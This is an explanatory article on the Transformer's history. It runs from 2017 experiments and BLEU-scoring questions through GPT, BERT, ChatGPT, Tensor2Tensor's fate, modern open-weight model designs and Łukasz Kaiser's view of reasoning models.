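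The results were well below those of the best specialized systems, with 21.2 BLEU against 26.0 for English-to-German translation. Joint training did help tasks with little data. The share of fully correct parse trees rose from 11.7 per cent with parsing alone to 14.5 per cent with all eight tasks. Adding only image classification to parsing raised it to 12.7 per cent, which led Kaiser and colleagues to suspect that even such different tasks share some useful computations.

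### Parsing and learning from less data

For the parsing experiment, the team trained a four-layer Transformer on the same 40,000 sentences as in 2014 and tuned only the dropout, learning rate and beam size, keeping the other settings from translation. According to Kaiser's release post, adding the data and adapting the model took a few days, and good results came within a week.

The Transformer scored 91.3 F1, compared with 88.3 for the 2014 LSTM with attention. A parser by Dyer and others scored 91.7 on the same data, and 93.3 in a version that modelled the sentence and its tree together. The Transformer scored 92.7 when millions of automatically parsed sentences were added to its training data. Vaswani and colleagues list the 2014 model at 92.1 in this setting, but the 2014 paper reported 92.5 for a single model.

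In his 2025 talk at OpenAI, Kaiser cited parsing as evidence that Transformers learn from less data. He argues more broadly that a computationally more powerful model needs fewer examples, as long as it can still be trained, and he counts the Transformer as more powerful because it has no fixed-size state. The parsing scores fit this view, since the Transformer led by 3 points when data was scarce and by 0.6 points or less when it was plentiful.

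But the 2014 LSTM had only 256 units in each of its three layers, while the Transformer used vectors of 1,024 numbers and a newer training recipe. Either difference could explain part of the lead. Dyer's parser was also a recurrent network, with tree structure built in, and it learned more from the 40,000 sentences than the Transformer did. The result is good evidence that the Transformer could learn a second task from a small dataset with little tuning. To show that self-attention itself needs less data, researchers would have to train both kinds of network on datasets of several sizes, with the same recipe and similar numbers of parameters.

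### How much came from the recipe

Chen, Firat and colleagues at Google (2018), including Parmar and Jones from the Transformer paper, compared the effects of training recipe and architecture on translation more closely. In *The Best of Both Worlds*, they added techniques from newer models to GNMT. The resulting recurrent network, RNMT+, used label smoothing, learning-rate warm-up, layer normalization and synchronous training, in which the GPUs wait for one another before each update. It also had four attention heads and a redesigned encoder.

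| Model | French BLEU | German BLEU | GPU-hours, French | GPU-hours, German |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNMT | 38.95 | 24.67 | – | – |
| Transformer, base | 39.43 | 27.26 | 1,440 | 272 |
| Transformer, big | 40.73 | 27.94 | 1,920 | 768 |
| RNMT+ | 41.00 | 28.49 | 3,840 | 1,280 |

The GPU-hours are the reported training times multiplied by the number of GPUs, 16 for the Transformers and 32 for RNMT+. The GNMT scores come from its original paper.

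RNMT+ slightly outscored the big Transformer, which was almost exactly the same size. A recurrent network could therefore match the Transformer's translation quality, so much of the Transformer's lead over GNMT can't have come from removing recurrence. The Transformer was still faster, needing half as much GPU time as RNMT+ for French and 60 per cent as much for German.

Chen and colleagues then removed one technique at a time and retrained the models on French. Without label smoothing, RNMT+ lost 0.7 points and the Transformer 0.2. With a single attention head, the losses were 0.6 and 0.9. Asynchronous training lowered RNMT+'s score by 1.3 points and made the Transformer unstable, and neither model trained at all without layer normalization. T2T included label smoothing and synchronous training from its first release, so the library plausibly improved results as well as saving time. We can't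 tell from the experiment how much the library improved results in 2017, because nobody published scores from the team's earlier code.

The recipe and the architecture also overlap, because multiple attention heads are part of the network and RNMT+ borrowed them from the Transformer. Chen and colleagues found that a Transformer encoder with a recurrent decoder scored 41.12, while a recurrent encoder with a Transformer decoder scored 39.92. Self-attention seemed to be better for encoding the source sentence, and recurrence for generating the translation.

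### Differences in BLEU scoring

In these experiments, the big Transformer scored 27.94 BLEU for German, compared with 28.4 in the original paper. Chen and colleagues averaged the scores of many checkpoints instead of averaging the checkpoints into one model, and they did not manually clean up the output. In their tests, clean-up such as converting punctuation marks to a standard form raised BLEU by about 0.6.

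BLEU scores also depend on the scoring script, because scripts differ in how they split text into the words that BLEU counts. In *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores*, Post (2018) scored one English-to-German system's output in several common ways. The results ranged from 25.8 to 26.6, and reached 27.2 when capitalization was ignored. Across 12 translation directions, the largest difference between methods was 1.8 points when capitalization counted. The WMT 2014 German test also exists in two versions, with 2,737 and 3,004 sentences, and researchers often don't say which they used.

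Post couldn't determine how Vaswani and colleagues had computed their scores, but thought they had probably split the reference translations into words themselves. Chen and colleagues wrote instead that Vaswani's team had used the official WMT script, which splits the text itself.

For German, the Transformer beat the best earlier single model by 2.4 points, which is more than any difference Post found for that language pair. For French, its lead in the conference paper was only 0.4 points. Post did not test French, but the spread was larger than 0.4 points in every translation direction Post tested.

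### Normalization in the paper and the code

T2T's code and the paper also came to differ in the network itself. The paper normalizes last, as in LayerNorm(x + Sublayer(x)). The version of T2T that Chen and colleagues used in 2018 normalizes first:

x + Sublayer(LayerNorm(x))

With this second order, the original x passes from layer to layer without rescaling, and the model normalizes the sum once more at the end. Chen and colleagues found the order very important for performance. The developers of fairseq, Facebook's translation toolkit, kept the paper's order as the default and offered T2T's as an option, noting in a code comment that T2T's developers considered theirs more robust.

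The network described in the 2017 paper thus differs from the one that the newer T2T code builds. The change probably came after the paper, since *Learning Deep Transformer Models for Machine Translation* (2019) contrasts "early versions" of the Transformer with recent implementations, including T2T. The difference therefore doesn't mean that the 2017 paper misdescribed its own experiments.

Normalizing first seems to help stability more than scores. *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture* (2020) links the 2017 paper's order to the need for learning-rate warm-up, but in *Transformers without Tears* (2019), normalizing first lowered the base Transformer's score on the WMT 2014 German task. Normalizing first has since become standard, according to *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025), because the original order can produce very large gradients that make training unstable.

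## From a translation model to large language models

"Attention Is All You Need" was well known before its formal publication. NIPS (2017), the conference now called NeurIPS, released three anonymous reviews of the paper. The first reviewer called it "already the talk of the community" and knew of many people trying to replicate it. The reviewer thought none of the techniques was very novel in itself, but called getting them to work together as well as an LSTM "a major achievement".

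The same reviewer had reimplemented the model and had to get many hyperparameters from the code because the paper left them out. Simple gradient descent, which works for an LSTM, seemed to fail on the Transformer, and the learning-rate schedule seemed to matter a lot. The third reviewer, who didn't mention trying the code, thought the paper gave enough detail for replication. The second reviewer asked for significance tests on the model variants and a separate test on long sentences.

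### An outside comparison

By December 2017 an Amazon team had built all three kinds of translation network into one toolkit. Hieber, Domhan and colleagues (2017), in *SOCKEYE*, tested them on the WMT 2017 data:

| Sockeye model | English to German, BLEU | Latvian to English, BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent | 24.83 | 15.73 |
| Convolutional | 24.59 | 15.82 |
| Transformer | 27.50 | 18.06 |

Elsewhere in the paper, they report figures of 25.55 and 15.92 for the recurrent model, which still puts the Transformer about two points ahead. They had not tuned the models extensively and offered only a rough comparison.

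They had more trouble with T2T itself. When they followed one of its ready-made setups for the 2014 German data, the translations were too short and scored far below the published result, and they never found the cause. A different setup worked. With it, T2T's Transformer scored 26.34 on the 2017 German test, below Sockeye's 27.50 and another toolkit, Marian, at 27.41, so the Transformer's advantage did not depend on its inventors' code.

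The Sockeye paper also helps to date the change in T2T's normalization. Version 1.2.7, which Hieber and colleagues used, already normalized before each part of a layer. They copied this order in Sockeye but used a simpler learning-rate schedule, which started at 0.0001 and cut the rate by 30 per cent whenever progress stalled. Sockeye's good results fit the later finding that warm-up was so important because of the original order in the 2017 paper.

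### Dropping the encoder

In January 2018 Kaiser, Shazeer and five colleagues at Google Brain published a Transformer without an encoder in *Generating Wikipedia by Summarizing Long Sequences* (Liu, Saleh et al., 2018). They trained it to write the opening section of a Wikipedia article from the article's title and a set of source documents, which combined the documents cited in the article with web search results. They had about 1.9 million articles for training.

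The sources for one article often ran to tens of thousands of words, too many for the network. A simple program therefore ranked the paragraphs by how well their words matched the title, and passed on the first L tokens. An ordinary Transformer would have read these tokens with its encoder and written the article with its decoder. Liu and colleagues instead joined the source tokens m and the article tokens y into one sequence, with a special separator δ between them:

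(m_1, …, m_n, δ, y_1, …, y_k)

They trained a decoder to predict every token of this sequence w from the tokens before it:

p(w) = Π_j p(w_j | w_1, …, w_{j−1})

To generate a new article, the user gives the model the sources and the separator, and the model continues from there, so summarizing becomes next-token prediction. Masked self-attention already covers the sources, so the model doesn't need a separate attention step from decoder to encoder. Dropping the encoder also removes almost half the parameters. Liu and colleagues suspected that an encoder and a decoder working in the same language both learn much of the same information.

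They trained all the models in T2T. The table shows the best result for each design. Lower log-perplexity is better, and ROUGE-L measures overlap with the real article.

| Model | Source tokens (L) | Log-perplexity | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM with attention | 500 | 5.05 | 12.7 |
| Encoder-decoder Transformer | 500 | 2.47 | 34.2 |
| Decoder-only Transformer | 4,000 | 2.22 | 33.6 |
| Decoder-only, cheaper attention | 11,000 | 2.05 | 36.2 |
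| Decoder-only, cheaper attention, 256 experts | 7,500 | 1.90 | 38.8 |

The decoder-only model's main advantage was that it could use longer inputs. The encoder-decoder model failed to learn at 2,000 source tokens, while the decoder-only one kept improving up to 4,000, where the GPU ran out of memory. With 500 source tokens, a decoder-only model reached a log-perplexity of 2.60, worse than the encoder-decoder's 2.47, though with far fewer parameters. The LSTM's poor result is weak evidence about recurrent networks, because it had just two layers of 128 units.

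To process sequences longer than 4,000 tokens, Liu and colleagues alternated two kinds of attention that need less computation. Some layers compared tokens only within blocks of 256. The others covered the whole sequence, but first used a convolution to reduce the number of keys and values to a third. In some versions, they also added a layer of feed-forward networks called "experts", with each token using only a few of them.

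One model had to generate a whole article from only its title. Given "Wings Over Kansas", the name of an aviation website, it wrote fluent articles about a chart-topping album and a 2010 film, neither of which existed.

### GPT and pre-training

OpenAI's first GPT model, also from 2018, used the decoder-only design. *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*, by Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues, describes the network as a "multi-layer Transformer decoder" and cites the Wikipedia paper for that design and the 2017 paper for the Transformer itself. Ilya Sutskever, one of its four authors, had written the Neural GPU paper with Kaiser.

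GPT differed from the Wikipedia model mainly in its training data. Liu and colleagues needed sources matched with finished articles, just as translation needs matched sentences. Radford and colleagues first trained their model to predict the next token in more than 7,000 unpublished books. This stage, called pre-training, required no labels. They then fine-tuned the model by training it further on a small labelled dataset for each task.

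For example, one task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another. The researchers joined the two sentences with a separator and fed the vector at the last position into one new layer, which produced the answer. The rest of the network kept the same design for every task. The model set records on nine of 12 datasets.

They also measured how much pre-training and the Transformer each contributed. The full model averaged 74.7 over eight tasks. Removing pre-training lowered the average by nearly 15 points, to 59.9, while replacing the Transformer with a pre-trained LSTM lowered it by less than six, to 69.1. The LSTM had only one layer and the Transformer had 12, so self-attention may not account for all of that difference.

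Radford and colleagues also tried using the model without fine-tuning. To classify a film review, they added "very" at the end and checked whether the model gave a higher probability to "positive" or "negative". Performance on such tests improved steadily during pre-training.

### BERT

A few months later, a team at Google kept the encoder and dropped the decoder. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) bases its network on the Transformer code in T2T and calls its implementation "almost identical to the original".

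Devlin and colleagues objected that GPT let each token use only the words to its left. In "I arrived at the bank after crossing the river", GPT has to process "bank" before it reaches "river". An encoder can use both sides, but it can't learn by predicting the next word, because the answer is already in its input. They therefore selected 15 per cent of the tokens at random and trained the model to recover them. They replaced most of these with a mask symbol, but because that symbol never appears in later use, they replaced some with random tokens and left the rest unchanged. The model was also trained to predict whether one passage followed another in the original text.

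The smaller BERT had 110 million parameters, the same as GPT, and averaged 79.6 on a set of language-understanding tasks, compared with 75.1 for GPT. The larger version, with 340 million parameters, averaged 82.1. Reading in both directions may not explain the whole difference, because BERT was also trained on about four times as much text, with 2.5 billion words of Wikipedia in addition to 800 million words of books.

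BERT was well suited to classifying text and finding answers in a passage. GPT's design was better suited to writing, since a model that predicts the next token can continue a text by repeating that step.

### GPT-3 and ChatGPT

OpenAI then made the decoder-only model much larger. GPT-3, released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters, about 800 times as many as the big Transformer of 2017, and OpenAI trained it on 300 billion tokens. Training took about 3 × 10²³ operations, more than 10,000 times the 2017 estimate. Users could often put a few examples of a task into the prompt instead of fine-tuning the model, and GPT-3 continued the pattern with its parameters unchanged.

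A model that continues text does not necessarily answer questions or follow instructions. To make ChatGPT, released in November 2022, OpenAI trained a successor of GPT-3 on example conversations written by people. People also ranked alternative answers, and a second model learned to predict their rankings. OpenAI then used reinforcement learning to make ChatGPT more likely to give answers that the second model scored highly.

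The network that Vaswani and colleagues built in 2017 learned from pairs of sentences and could only translate. But its design made later scaling practical, because a decoder can learn from every position of a long text at once.

### What happened to Tensor2Tensor

T2T influenced the library from the company Hugging Face that largely took its place. Wolf, Debut and colleagues (2019) write in *Transformers* that "the pioneering tensor2tensor library" and BERT's code inspired the newer library's structure. Each of its models has a tokenizer, a Transformer and a "head" that produces the output for a particular task, much like T2T's bottom, body and top.

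T2T had mainly helped researchers share training settings. After BERT and GPT, many people wanted the trained parameters instead, because they couldn't afford to repeat the pre-training. Hugging Face let them download a model with two lines of code and upload their own. By 2020 its public collection held 2,097 models.

Google's developers eventually deprecated T2T and directed users to Trax, a newer library that Kaiser also co-wrote. Trax did not become a standard either. Most researchers outside Google moved to the PyTorch framework and Hugging Face's library, while Google's teams adopted other software, including Flax and T5X.

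### What remains of the 2017 design

Companies rarely publish the details of their leading models, but anyone can inspect models with open weights. One well-documented example is gpt-oss-120b, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in August 2025.

| Part | Transformer, 2017 | gpt-oss-120b, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | Encoder and decoder, six layers each | Decoder only, 36 layers |
| Parameters | 65 or 213 million | 117 billion, about 5 billion in use for each token |
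| Position | Sines and cosines added to the embeddings | Rotation of queries and keys |
| Normalization | After each part of a layer | Before each part, in a simpler form |
| Feed-forward | One network per layer | 128 experts per layer, four in use for each token |
| Attention | All permitted positions in every layer | Only the latest 128 tokens in every second layer |

The core of the newer model is almost the same as the original Transformer's. It still uses scaled dot-product attention with multiple heads, residual connections, and a mask that hides later tokens.

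The new position method uses the same geometry as the old one. It splits each query and key into pairs of numbers and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. If a query at position 12 is rotated by 12θ and a key at position 9 by 9θ, their positions affect the dot product only through the difference, 3θ. The attention scores therefore reflect relative positions directly, whereas Vaswani and colleagues had hoped their network would learn to use them.

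Most of the other changes save computation or memory. A decoder stores the keys and values of earlier tokens as it generates text, to avoid recomputing them. In gpt-oss-120b, groups of eight query heads share one set of keys and values, which cuts the storage needed to an eighth. The 2018 Wikipedia model already had experts and local attention, though in a different form.

Some newer models replace some of the attention layers. In Alibaba's Qwen3-Next, from September 2025, three of every four layers update a fixed-size state, as a recurrent network does, but in a form that GPUs can train in parallel. The fourth uses full attention, so the model can still look up individual earlier tokens.

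Several of the Transformer's inventors want to improve on it. Aidan Gomez said in 2024 that the world needed something better. In October 2025, Llion Jones said he was tired of the Transformer and would spend much less time on it. He argued that competitive pressure was keeping researchers from exploring alternatives. Noam Shazeer, who had led pre-training for Google's Gemini models, joined OpenAI in June 2026. His job there is to look for new architectures and keep developing the Transformer, according to 龙玥's 2026 article *谷歌天才研究员Shazeer跳槽OpenAI* on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn.

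### Kaiser's account of reasoning models

Kaiser considers architecture less important. In his October 2025 talk at OpenAI, where he was then a researcher, he compared recurrent networks, Transformers and reasoning models by how much space and computation each can use. A reasoning model is usually a Transformer that generates tokens for its own use, called a chain of thought, before it answers. In the table, n is the length of the text and c is the length of the chain of thought.

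| Model | Working space | Computation | Parallel training | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network | Constant | Grows with n | Poor | Any text |
| Transformer | Grows with n | Grows with n² | Good | Any text |
| Reasoning model | Grows with n + c | Grows with (n + c)² | Poor | Answers that can be checked |

A language model lengthens its own context as it writes. If it writes 10,000 tokens in response to a 100-token question, the number of token pairs rises about 10,000-fold. A Transformer applies the same number of layers to every token, however hard the question, so writing more tokens gives it more steps to work on a hard one. In Kaiser's Neural GPU, by contrast, the length of the input determined the number of steps.

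According to Kaiser, adding layers had become too expensive. Sometime between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, OpenAI's models solved about 35 per cent of a set of school maths problems. The trend suggested that reaching 60 per cent would take a model with hundreds of trillions of parameters, and the internet did not have enough text to train it.

The chain of thought needs a different kind of training because choosing a word is an all-or-nothing step, which gradients can't pass through in the usual way. OpenAI lets the model try a problem, checks the final answer and reinforces the chains that led to correct answers. The model can also learn to use tools. Kaiser's example is a question about a zoo's opening hours. An ordinary language model can answer only if it has memorized them, while a reasoning model that has learned to search the web can look them up for any zoo.

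Kaiser sees reasoning models as further evidence that more powerful models learn from less data. On the AIME, a difficult American high-school maths exam, a GPT-4 model scored about 13 per cent and OpenAI's first full reasoning model, o1, scored 83 per cent. The extra training that taught o1 to reason was very effective and used far less data than pre-training. But o1 started from a model that had already learned from much of the internet, and it used far more computation on each answer, so the scores don't measure how much data a reasoning model would need if it were trained from scratch.

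Kaiser named four limits of reasoning models. They wrote one token at a time, which made poor use of parallel hardware. Their chains of thought had to fit in the Transformer's context, which takes a lot of compute to extend. They needed a pre-trained model to start from. The fourth limit, which he considered the most important, was that they could learn only from problems whose answers a program or another model could verify. Mathematics and code have many such problems, but nobody can check in the same way whether a joke was right for its audience.

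Kaiser doubted that changes to the architecture alone would overcome these limits. He thought progress would depend more on how models learn their chains of thought, including what to reward and how to work out which steps deserve credit.
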